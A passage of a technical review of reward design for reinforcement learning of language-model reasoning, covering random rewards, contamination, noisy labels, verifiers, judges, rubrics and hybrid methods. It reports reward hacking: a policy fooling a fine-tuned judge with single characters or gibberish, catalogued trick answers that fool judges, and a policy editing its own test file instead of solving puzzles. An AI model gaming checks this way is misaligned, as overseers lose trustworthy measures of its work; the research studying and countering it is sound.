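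Prompting gave similar gains without training. Forcing each answer to begin with a sentence saying it would use Python raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same sentence lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy from 36.8% to 15.2%. A follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, describes an irrelevant prompt that improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 19.4 points over the default prompt, nearly as much as 300 steps of training on random rewards.

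This also helps explain why rewarding the word "python" improved accuracy in Qwen2.5-Math models but destroyed it in the keyword experiments of Egashira and colleagues. The difference fits their idea of conditional advantage, since in Qwen2.5-Math the word was already associated with correct answers. When Shao and colleagues rewarded boxed answers only if they contained no Python, the gain from the format reward vanished. The gain from wrong labels remained on MATH-500, so code can't fully explain the improvements.

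### Does clipping supply the missing signal?

Random rewards alone give the average update no direction, so something else must cause training to amplify a habit. Shao and colleagues propose that clipping gives the update a direction, and they include this explanation in the abstract of their paper's February 2026 revision.

With random rewards, clipping pulls a token's probability back only when it leaves the allowed range. A token at 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which it can never reach because probabilities cannot exceed 1, so clipping can only pull it back up after a large fall. Clipping therefore helps keep likely tokens likely, which could favour a common habit such as writing code.

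In the first test of this idea, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved with clipping. The researchers tried three ways of removing clipping, and none produced the same improvement over 650 steps. But they report that unclipped runs varied a great deal between seeds, with some improving and others getting worse.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, got a different result with the same model and training problems. Several of their unclipped runs improved, while some clipped runs declined. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the objective is typically at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping, and conclude that clipping can't supply a meaningful learning signal.

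The runs showing that accuracy can rise without clipping are stronger evidence against the clipping explanation than the calculation is. The calculation compares the typical sizes of the noise and the correction, but with random rewards the noise averages zero, while the smaller correction may not. A correction that always pushes in the same direction grows in proportion to the number of steps, whereas the noise grows only with the square root of that number. If such a correction were 1/17 the size of the noise, it would match the noise after about 290 steps, roughly the length of these runs, though real corrections won't be that consistent.

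Differences in setup may explain part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues told the model to put its final answer in a box and say that Shao and colleagues did not. But Shao and colleagues describe using Qwen's official system prompt, which contains that instruction, so the exact difference is unclear. It matters because this model is so sensitive to prompts. Chen and colleagues also discuss a third team, Oertell and colleagues, who found no consistent gain from random rewards. They trained on MATH instead of DeepScaleR, cut responses off at 1,024 tokens, halved the batch size and used a fifth of the learning rate.

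In Chen and colleagues' runs, entropy fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in both cases, so the direction of the entropy change doesn't determine whether accuracy improves.

### Memorised test problems

The gains could also arise because the model has already seen the test problems. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often they reproduced the rest word for word.

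| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |

When given only part of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer 53.6% of the time, although the partial text often left out the question. On LiveMathBench, it was correct 2% of the time. These results are hard to explain without memorisation.

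That establishes contamination but doesn't show that it causes the gains from random rewards. To test this, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with long random expressions and trained on 700 of them. Correct rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score above the best of 16 attempts by the model before this training. Random rewards gave unstable results with little or no gain, and rewarding only wrong answers made performance collapse.

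The comparison changes more than contamination. The answers have many decimal places, so an exact match would almost never succeed, and the researchers used a graded reward instead:

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right),$$

where $a$ is the model's answer and $b$ the right one. If $b$ is 100, an answer of 100.2 earns 0.90 and an answer of 101 earns 0.495. Long decimal arithmetic also leaves less room for a change of format or style to help. The failure of random rewards on these problems is what the contamination account predicts, but other accounts predict it too.

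Wu and colleagues also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH-500 when they wrapped the problem in the official chat template. Much of the apparent gain from training can be explained without memorisation, because it only brought the model back to the accuracy it already had without the template.

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) searches for layers that retrieve memorised answers after a model is trained on random or wrong rewards. Its tests treat a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before this training and correctly afterwards. This assumes much of what the study sets out to explain, because a model that had only changed its style would also get right some questions it had previously got wrong.

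### Is it the strength of the model?

Chen and colleagues think that random rewards can improve a model without clipping or contamination. They found gains from random rewards in a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and in QwQ-32B, a larger reasoning model, but found no comparable gains in the weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder AIME problems, its accuracy fluctuated but did not improve much. Their explanation is that random rewards do less harm to a model that is usually right.

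The distilled Llama is an imperfect test of contamination. The paper says in one place that the model's base and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, but an appendix calls the Llama family uncontaminated. Without clipping, the distilled model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then fell sharply when the gradients exploded.

The mathematical argument also explains less than it seems to. If $n_c$ of $G$ responses are correct, exact rewards give the correct ones a total reward above the mean of

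$$\frac{n_c(G-n_c)}{G}.$$

Chen and colleagues prove that coin-flip rewards reduce this total by an amount whose average equals the total and whose variance is a quarter of it. In a group of 16, the variance is 1.0 when eight responses are correct and 0.23 when 15 are, which can explain why stronger models have smoother accuracy curves. But since the average reduction equals the total, correct responses have an average advantage of zero at every level of accuracy, so the formula can't explain why a strong model's accuracy goes up. It also gives the same values for one correct response as for 15.

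### Wrong labels that were right

With a wrong label, the same answer gets the same score every time, whereas a coin-flip reward can vary. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) re-examined the wrong labels used by Shao and colleagues, which came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's supposed mistakes, and found that eight in a sample of 20 were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the key listed only one. In other cases, the checker had marked an equivalent form of the answer as wrong.

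Zhu and Kang then had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to each problem, compared the labels with that list using Math-Verify, and had GPT-5 judge the remaining labels. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. If 16.4% were the true share of correct labels, a sample of 20 would contain eight or more correct labels only about 1% of the time, so some correct labels may remain in the data. However, a final manual check of 100 of the judge's decisions found no errors.

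Researchers trained the same model on the cleaned set of wrong labels, on correct labels, and on random whole-number labels from 1 to 1,000.

| Training reward | Result |
|---|---|
| The model's own mistakes as labels | 8.5 to 10.0 points below correct labels |
| Random whole numbers as labels | 6.7 to 27.8 points below the untrained model |

The two kinds of wrong label probably have such different effects because the policy matches one far more often than the other. The model can easily reproduce a mistake it already tends to make, and it still has to write a complete solution with a readable answer to earn the reward. Training on these labels gave results similar to or worse than rewarding any boxed answer. A serious attempt rarely matches a random number. When one does, it is usually wrong and the only rewarded answer in its group, so GRPO reinforces it strongly. This explanation is an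 inference from the advantage formula, and Zhu and Kang didn't test it.

"Destructive" here means worse than correct labels. The model trained on its own mistakes still beat the untrained model with a single attempt, but scored up to 6.1 points lower with several. Cleaning the labels may not have caused the whole difference from the earlier study, where wrong labels trailed correct ones by only five points on MATH-500, because Zhu and Kang also used ten times the learning rate that Chen and colleagues give for that study. Contaminated labels also can't explain the gains from rewarding answers by coin flip, which uses no labels.

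The finding most relevant to practice is that ordinary human errors in training data reduce accuracy. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 training examples in BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Across five models, training on the uncorrected examples gave accuracy 5 to 12 points lower than training on the corrected ones. On mathematics with half the labels wrong, Dr. GRPO, DAPO and the forward correction of Cai and colleagues did no better than plain GRPO. These errors aren't random, so they are a harder test for the correction.

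### Random rewards as a probe of capability

In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (September 2026), Mao, Yu and colleagues prove that if rewards are independent of the prompts, responses and training history, replacing the checker with any other would not change the distribution of training runs. Improvement under such rewards therefore indicates what a model can reach without being told which answers are right.

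They applied this to checkpoints from OLMo-2-7B's pretraining, using newly generated arithmetic word problems and 500 training steps. After 34 billion tokens of pretraining, neither correct nor random rewards helped by more than half a point on average. By the end of pretraining, correct rewards raised accuracy by 79.5 points from 2.5%, but random rewards added only 4.3. After another 5 billion tokens, in a later phase with more carefully selected data, random rewards added 26.8 points on average. Because the problems were synthetic, memorised answers can't fully explain this gain.

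Chen and colleagues propose that the quality of the model's own answers was responsible. To test this, Mao and colleagues trained the last two checkpoints on the same stored responses with the same random rewards. Each row covers 16 runs.

| Checkpoint that wrote the responses | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
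| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from the same material, so the gain also depends on the model being trained. The evidence is stronger in the last two rows than in the second, where the single run that reached 80% accounts for nearly all of the average gain. The other 15 runs in that row gained about 0.4 points each.

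The prompt also affected the results. When random tokens replaced the question but the instruction to solve a mathematics problem remained, the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the prompt contained only random tokens, no run exceeded 23%.

The best of many runs tends to overstate the gain, because picking it requires the correct answers, which the method is supposed to do without. Average gains are more trustworthy, but they were unstable. Across twelve checkpoints from the later phase, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only be learning to produce its answers more reliably, which would be a real but shallow improvement.

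### Controls for a study of rewards

Given these results, a study should at least train the same checkpoint with random rewards and with a format-only reward, on the same prompts and for the same number of steps, before crediting a gain to its reward. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the correct reward raised the MATH-500 score by 29.1 points, only 7.7 more than the coin flip did. A learned reward model that gained 22 points in the same setup would look nearly as good as an exact checker, but it would have done no better than chance. Each baseline needs several seeds because scores can rise or fall sharply in a single random-reward run.

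Prompting is a baseline that takes less compute. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model claimed to reason better after RL training should at least beat the same model before RL training when the latter is given a few worked examples or told to reason step by step. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the starting score should be the best score from several ordinary prompts, tried with and without the chat template.

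Testing several model families guards against mistaking behavior peculiar to one family for a general effect. But models in the same family can also respond differently. Training on 5 billion tokens changed OLMo-2's response to random rewards, so the baselines have to use the exact checkpoint under study.

The test problems should be newer than the model's pretraining data. AIME 2025 was new enough for the models here, but it has only 30 problems. Generated problems can provide a much larger test of unseen problems, but a narrow one. Using both would show whether a gain depends on familiar problems, without relying on a few competition questions or on arithmetic alone.

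## Choosing between verifiable and learned rewards for reasoning

Program checks, model judges and learned reward models have different weaknesses, so the best results often come from combining two of them.

### What each reward does best

The case for using a program check is strongest when answers are short enough for it to compare. The check takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, and a developer can read its code to see why it rejected an answer. In mathematics it rarely accepts a wrong answer, so nearly every answer that training reinforces is correct.

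A verifiable reward gives a sparse signal on hard problems. If a policy solves a problem 1% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight attempts ($0.99^8 \approx 0.92$) contain no correct answer and so give no update. The policy would need 69 attempts for an even chance of at least one success.

A model judge can score many more tasks than a program can. For example, it can recognise that two long formulas are equivalent or check whether a medical answer mentions a dangerous drug interaction. It can also write out its reasons for a person to check. A judge that outputs only yes or no gives rewards as sparse as a program's, but one that grades several criteria gives partial credit.

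A learned reward model gives the densest signal, with an update from almost every group, and it scores each response in only one pass. This dense signal is useful if the reward model can tell a nearly correct attempt from a hopeless one.

| | Program check | Model judge | Learned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks covered | Short answers, code with tests, formal proofs | Almost any, most reliably with a reference answer or rubric | Tasks similar to its training data |
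| Density of signal | None when a whole group passes or fails | The same for yes-or-no verdicts, denser with a rubric | An update from almost every group |
| Usual direction of error | Rejects correct maths answers, accepts wrong programs when tests are few | Varies, but often accepts wrong answers | Scores some wrong answers above correct ones |
| Resistance to hacking | High for answer matching, lower if the policy can edit the tests | Varies widely between judges | Low in long runs |
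| Cost per response | Very low, except for slow test suites | From under 0.01 cents to 13 cents in one study of rubrics | One pass through the model |
| Ease of audit | Anyone can read the code and rerun it | Reasons are readable but may not explain the verdict | Only a number to inspect |

### A program check with a model as backup

One way to combine the first two is to run the program first and ask a model only about the answers the program rejects. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this on mathematics in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They had GPT-4o label 8,000 responses to problems from four training datasets, after confirming on a sample that its labels closely matched human ones.

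On responses from a strong 32-billion-parameter model, three rule-based checkers had a precision above 99%, so almost every answer they accepted was correct. They accepted an average of 86% of correct answers (their recall), but one checker's recall was only 47% on a set of general science questions.

Huang and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR. With a rule-based checker alone, the average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0% to 55.0%. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model as backup, the average reached 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer. About two-thirds of the extra gain came from two benchmarks, the 2024 AIME and Minerva Math. Each score comes from the best checkpoint of a run, so these results would not show a later decline.

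Such a decline happened when they fine-tuned the backup model to verify answers. On responses that the rules had rejected, fine-tuning raised its recall from 49% to 62% and its precision from 68% to 73%. But when the model was used as a training reward, the reward jumped after about 450 iterations while GPT-4o's assessment of the policy's responses fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long gibberish. The best checkpoint scored 55.6%, hardly better than with rules alone.

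The researchers tested which judges had this weakness by trying 13 kinds of trick answer on 471 problems. The table gives the success rates for two of the 13 kinds.

| Judge | Empty symbols | Misleading opening | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B, as released | 23.6% | 21.7% | No hacking |
| DeepSeek 1.5B, fine-tuned | 29.5% | 35.0% | Hacking after about 450 iterations |
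| xVerify 3B | 0.2% | 0.2% | No hacking |

The released DeepSeek model was nearly as easy to fool with empty symbols as the fine-tuned one, but the policy never exploited this weakness. Huang and colleagues suggest their policy was too weak to find the trick. If so, a stronger policy or a longer run could still find it.

xVerify gives its verdict directly, while the DeepSeek judges write out their reasoning first. During training with xVerify, the reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's assessment. The researchers recommend such judges because a misleading answer has no written reasoning to steer. But xVerify also differs from the DeepSeek judges in size and training data. And Qwen2.5-72B, a general model that does write out its reasoning, accepted only 0.4% of the empty symbols, so judges that reason in text are not all easy to fool.

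### Answers that rules can't compare

A model judge helps more when correct answers can take many forms. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad et al., 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on two datasets. Most answers in DeepScaleR are numbers or short expressions. Answers in the Principia Collection, the paper's own dataset, are equations, inequalities, intervals, sets, matrices and piecewise functions.

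They trained on each dataset with three checkers: Math-Verify, a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to verify answers (general-verifier), and the general-purpose model GPT-OSS-120B. The table shows average scores on eight benchmarks. The untrained model scored 13.3%.

| Checker used in training | DeepScaleR | Principia Collection |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 28.7% | 16.3% |
| general-verifier | 29.9% | 9.5% |
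| GPT-OSS-120B | 30.5% | 31.8% |

The choice of checker changed the result by less than two points when answers were simple, but training on complex answers worked only with some checkers. The two weaker checkers also hurt performance on problems with numerical answers. The model scored 12.5% on the 2024 AIME before Principia training. After training, it scored 5.5% with Math-Verify as the checker, 0.4% with general-verifier, and 22.7% with GPT-OSS-120B.

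The result for general-verifier is surprising because the verifier agreed with human annotators on 82.7% of 168 disputed answers. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that even a slightly imperfect verifier can do serious damage. More specifically, the policy may have found answers that general-verifier wrongly accepts. In Huang and colleagues' tests, general-verifier accepted 22.1% of answers with a misleading opening and 18.1% of gibberish answers. Comparing the rewards it gave during training with a trusted reward would show whether this happened.

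Math-Verify's agreement on the same 168 answers was only 6.0%, but that figure is a poor measure of its ordinary accuracy because the set contains only answers on which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed. Exactly one of the two is right on each answer. GPT-OSS-120B also had an advantage in the training comparison because it had written the Principia problems and supplied the reference answers. Its success may partly reflect familiarity with its own notation.

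The paper also compares the three kinds of reward on a smaller policy, Qwen3-1.7B. A 32-billion-parameter judge that reasoned in writing and compared several responses at once did better than both Math-Verify and an 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model. Its lead was largest after training on hard-to-verify problems. Written reasoning may not explain the whole difference, because the judge was four times the size of the reward model and the method trains it on the policy's own responses. This training mattered in Aggarwal and colleagues' results, where judges trained on the policy's responses beat even the larger GPT-OSS-120B used with a prompt alone.

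### Learned scores within limits set by a checker

A developer may want the density of a learned score without letting it override a program's verdict. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, propose a method for this called HERO. They first compared the two signals on 750 responses to problems whose answers are hard to verify. The best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of correct answers and no wrong ones. For the reward model AceMath-7B-RM, the errors depend on the threshold:

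| Lowest accepted score | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |
| 5 | 73.8% | 23.9% | 0.50 |
| 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

The rule-based checker's $J$ was 0.68, higher than the reward model's at any of these thresholds. Even at the strictest threshold, the reward model accepted 18.1% of wrong answers, about nine times the 2.0% it accepted in the earlier test with artificially corrupted solutions.

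HERO splits each group into responses that the checker accepts and responses that it rejects. Within each part, it rescales the reward model's scores $s_i$ to run from 0 to 1, and then places them in a narrow range:

$$u_i = \frac{s_i - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min} + \epsilon}, \qquad
\hat r_i = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u_i & \text{if rejected,} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta u_i & \text{if accepted.} \end{cases}$$

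Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the width of the two ranges. With both at 0.05, rejected responses get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones between 0.95 and 1.05. The table shows a worked example with a group of four responses, in which the reward model scores a wrong answer above a correct one.

| Checker's verdict | Reward model's score | Advantage from that score alone | HERO reward | HERO advantage |
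|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 4 | +1.34 | 1.05 | +1.09 |
| Accepted | 2 | −0.45 | 0.95 | +0.90 |
| Rejected | 3 | +0.45 | 0.05 | −0.90 |
| Rejected | 1 | −1.34 | −0.05 | −1.09 |

In a mixed group, the checker therefore determines the sign of the advantage and the reward model only adjusts its size. When the checker rejects every answer, the reward model alone determines the advantages. If it scores four rejected answers 4, 2, 1 and 1, GRPO gives them advantages of +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82, whatever the value of $\alpha$, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. This gives HERO a signal from groups where the checker alone provides none, but narrowing the reward model's range doesn't reduce the effect of its errors there.

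#### Results and ablations

Tao and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B-Base a short round of supervised training, then used reinforcement learning to train it on three sets of 2,000 problems. Each cell below gives the average score on four easy-to-verify benchmarks, then on two hard-to-verify ones. Before reinforcement learning, the scores were 48.2% and 47.1%.

| Training problems | Reward model alone | Rules alone | HERO |
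|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 56.4%, 54.6% | 58.3%, 57.1% | 62.0%, 66.3% |
| Hard to verify | 55.1%, 53.7% | 47.4%, 54.2% | 56.8%, 56.5% |
| Half of each | 55.1%, 54.0% | 56.1%, 58.9% | 58.8%, 64.1% |

HERO had the highest average in every comparison, including those with a second base model, OctoThinker-8B. Its biggest gain on hard-to-verify tests came after training on easy-to-verify problems, where the checker's verdicts are most accurate. With hard-to-verify training problems, it beat the reward model alone by less than three points.

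On the hard-to-verify tests, HERO's largest lead over rules alone was on HardVerify-Math, where HERO scored 73.2% and rules alone scored 61.0% after training on easy-to-verify problems. This benchmark has 250 problems, and GPT-4o judged one answer to each. The gap is about three times the standard error from sampling problems, which doesn't include variation between training runs. The reward model's scores on all four easy-to-verify benchmarks are identical after training on hard-to-verify problems and on a mix of both kinds, which suggests a copying error in one of those two table rows.

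The ablations suggest that most of the benefit comes from ranking rejected responses. Applying graded scores only to those responses raised the easy-to-verify average from 59.4% to 61.4% and the hard-to-verify score from 62.2% to 68.4%. Using a reward model with 72 billion parameters instead of 7 billion made little difference, raising the easy-to-verify average by 0.8 points and lowering the hard-to-verify score by 1.8.

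HERO also multiplies every reward in a group by a weight that increases with the spread of the reward model's scores. Tao and colleagues report that this added 1.2 points on easy tests and 3.8 on the hard one. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so multiplying them all by the same number leaves every advantage unchanged. The weight can matter only if the training code applies it after this division or omits the division. Otherwise, the gain must be chance variation between runs.

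### Rubrics for tasks without a single right answer

Each criterion in a rubric for an open-ended task has a weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights.

Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for asking about current medication and −4 for stating a dangerous dose. A response that does all three earns $(5+3-4)/8 = 0.5$.

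In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) asked how good the judge needs to be. They trained Qwen3 models with GRPO on medical, legal and financial questions with expert rubrics, using up to 12 judges. Three expensive models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) then scored the trained policies. These three also graded a fixed set of responses, and each training judge's agreement score is its F1 score (which combines precision and recall) against those grades. The table shows some results for Qwen3 8B on a mix of ordinary and hard medical questions.

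| Training judge | Agreement (F1) | Policy's score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| No training | – | 0.33 |

A judge's agreement with the expensive models is only a rough guide to how well it trains a policy. Across all 12 judges, the rank correlation between agreement and the policy's score is about 0.3 on this set and 0.55 on the hard questions alone. The weakest judge, LFM2 24B, did have low agreement, and it barely improved this policy and ruined the smallest one. But Qwen3 8B agreed with the expensive models as often as Gemma 4 26B did, and it still left policies of all three sizes far below their starting scores, for reasons Plesner and colleagues don't know.

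The relationship is weak partly because GRPO uses only differences within a group. If a judge wrongly credits the same criterion in all eight responses, its agreement falls but no advantage changes. If it makes that mistake in only one response, its agreement falls less, but every advantage in the group changes. F1 also ignores the criteria's weights, so an error on a 1-point criterion counts as much as one on a 10-point criterion.

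The graders differed far more in price than in training results. At the recorded prices, grading 1,000 medical responses cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B. Grading the roughly 96,000 responses in a full run would cost about $12,800 with Opus and $43 with Gemma. Policies trained with Gemma scored on average 0.010 below the best policy in each comparison. However, the researchers picked Gemma after seeing the training results, and no policy was trained with Opus for comparison.

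The runs also lacked controlled repeats with different seeds, so small gaps between judges may be noise. In the legal and financial runs, average response length grew from about 2,000 tokens to 4,900, close to the limit of 5,000. The training judges and the expensive judges may both favor long answers, which could partly explain the final scores.

#### A judge's mistake and a bad rubric

In the medical example, the reward should be 0.5. If the judge overlooks the dangerous dose, the reward is 1. If the rubric has no criterion about doses, the reward is also 1, even with a perfect judge. Both errors affect the policy in the same way, but fixing the first requires a more accurate judge, while fixing the second requires adding the missing criterion to the rubric.

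Regrading responses with a better judge and the same rubric can reveal where the original judge misapplied the criteria, but not what the rubric omits. Finding omissions requires an expert to read and assess the responses without the rubric. The cheap-verifier experiments measure only the judges' errors, because the expensive models applied the same rubrics as the training judges. Two human experts also reviewed 50 of Opus's verdicts and found no mistakes, but with a sample that small, the true error rate could still be as high as 6%. The experts checked only whether Opus had applied the criteria correctly, not whether the criteria were the right ones.

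A rubric can also become outdated during training. An expert who writes criteria for an untrained model's faults can't foresee every fault that appears after hundreds of updates, so someone needs to read new responses as training continues.

### The probability of a reference answer

Some tasks have a reference answer but no reliable way to compare it with the policy's answer. The policy itself can then supply the reward. After it writes its reasoning $z$ for a prompt $x$, the training system measures how likely the policy is to continue with the reference answer $y^*$:

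$$r = \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x, z).$$

VeriFree, a method from 2025, trains on this probability, and Tao and colleagues describe its performance as on par with methods that use a verifier. The probability equals the average exact-match reward the policy would get if it wrote many answers after the same reasoning. The policy therefore gets a graded signal without having to produce the correct answer by chance. Reasoning that gives the correct answer a probability of 1% gets ten times the reward of reasoning that gives it 0.1%, whereas scoring one sampled answer by exact match would usually give both zero.

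It also shares the main weakness of exact match. Suppose the reference is "0.5", and after sound reasoning the policy gives "1/2" a probability of 0.7 and "0.5" a probability of 0.2. The reward is 0.2, although the policy answers correctly at least 90% of the time.

Long answers cause a further problem, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a three-token answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.08. RLPR, a related method, uses the average instead, which is 0.63 here. One unlikely token then lowers the reward much less, but the reward is no longer the probability of generating the whole answer.

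### Demonstrations added to a checker

A program may check correctness well and still miss something that users care about. For example, a patch can pass every test by rewriting a whole function when one line was wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use demonstrations to supply what the checker misses. Their method, VARL, trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell demonstrations from the policy's outputs. The reward is

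$$r = (\text{1 if the checker accepts, otherwise 0}) \times D,$$

where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is a demonstration. A wrong answer earns nothing, however human it looks.

On bug fixing, VARL raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy from 50% to 65%, about the same as training on tests alone. The model trained with VARL made edits close in size to human fixes, whereas the one trained on tests alone tended to rewrite the code from scratch.

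A separate experiment used a flawed checker. The policy had to solve an arithmetic puzzle but could also edit the file that tested its solution. Trained with the checker alone, it learned to edit the tests instead of doing the arithmetic. With a KL penalty, it still cheated in more than 96% of responses at every penalty strength the researchers tried. With VARL, it cheated in about 1% of responses, and true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%.

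The discriminator works against cheating because it keeps learning during training. An ideal discriminator gives an output the value

$$D = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi},$$

where $\rho$ is how common such outputs are among demonstrations and $\pi$ how common they are among the policy's outputs. In this experiment, 10% of the demonstrations cheated. If 90% of the policy's outputs cheat, a cheating output gets $0.1/(0.1+0.9) = 0.1$ and an honest one gets 0.9. If only 10% cheat, both get 0.5. The formula therefore explains why cheating can't take over, but not why it fell to 1%, well below its share of the demonstrations.

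The demonstrations in this experiment came from OpenAI's o4-mini rather than people. Nearly all were honest, and a similar set with more cheating might have protected the policy less. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that training a policy and a discriminator together can be unstable. The method also depends on the discriminator's input. When the discriminator was given whole stories in a writing task, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the policy's stories then swung up and down. Giving it short descriptions of plot, style and tone made training more stable.

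### What developers report using

Model developers mostly report choosing the type of reward by task. DeepSeek's R1 is still the clearest example, with programs scoring reasoning tasks and learned reward models scoring general requests. Plesner and colleagues describe verifiable rewards as the method of choice for reasoning, citing 2026 reports on Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They also cite the Microsoft report, along with Xiaomi's report on MiMo-V2.6, for the use of rewards for style, consistency or length in addition to correctness. These citations show that verifiable rewards remain standard at the frontier, but they don't specify which checkers each developer uses or how much of its training uses a judge.

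The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes how one team chose its mathematics checker. The developers examined several rule-based checkers by hand on a small set of problems and discarded two. They then ran the rest on responses they had already generated when estimating problem difficulty, and compared the verdicts with human judgments. They chose Math-Verify, although it can fail on unusual formatting and on problems with several answers. They also warn that parsing the reference answer can change its meaning, which would make the checker compare correct responses with the wrong target. Developers can repeat this procedure before training, using responses from the policy they plan to train.

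### When each choice is reasonable

A program check alone is reasonable when it correctly grades nearly all of the policy's answers and most prompts produce both successes and failures. If a prompt almost never produces a success, easier problems or more samples can restore the training signal without adding a new source of error. For experiments on training dynamics, either change is usually better than adding a learned score.

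A model judge is worth adding as a backup when a sample of the answers the program rejected contains many correct ones. The judge should first pass a test with empty, meaningless and misleading answers, because accuracy on ordinary answers didn't predict which judges a policy would exploit. When answers have many equivalent forms, as matrices and long formulas do, the judge may have to grade every response. In that case, the evidence favours a strong general-purpose model over a small specialised one, with a different model or a person checking a sample of accepted responses throughout the run.

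Learned scores are most defensible for ranking responses that a program has already sorted into accepted and rejected. They are useful when many groups contain only wrong responses and the reward model can rank pairs of wrong responses from the current policy clearly better than chance. A learned score makes sense as the only reward for reasoning mainly in short runs, and only if the developer has a trusted measure of correctness for deciding when to stop.

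Rubrics suit tasks where experts can agree on what a good response contains, and an inexpensive judge may be enough to apply them. A developer choosing among such judges should run a short training trial with each, since Qwen3 8B would have passed on agreement scores alone. Rewards based on the probability of a reference answer fit tasks with short answers that have one usual wording. Demonstrations are worth using when a checker already measures correctness but passes both good and bad solutions, and when the developer has enough examples of the good ones (the bug-fixing experiment used 22,000).
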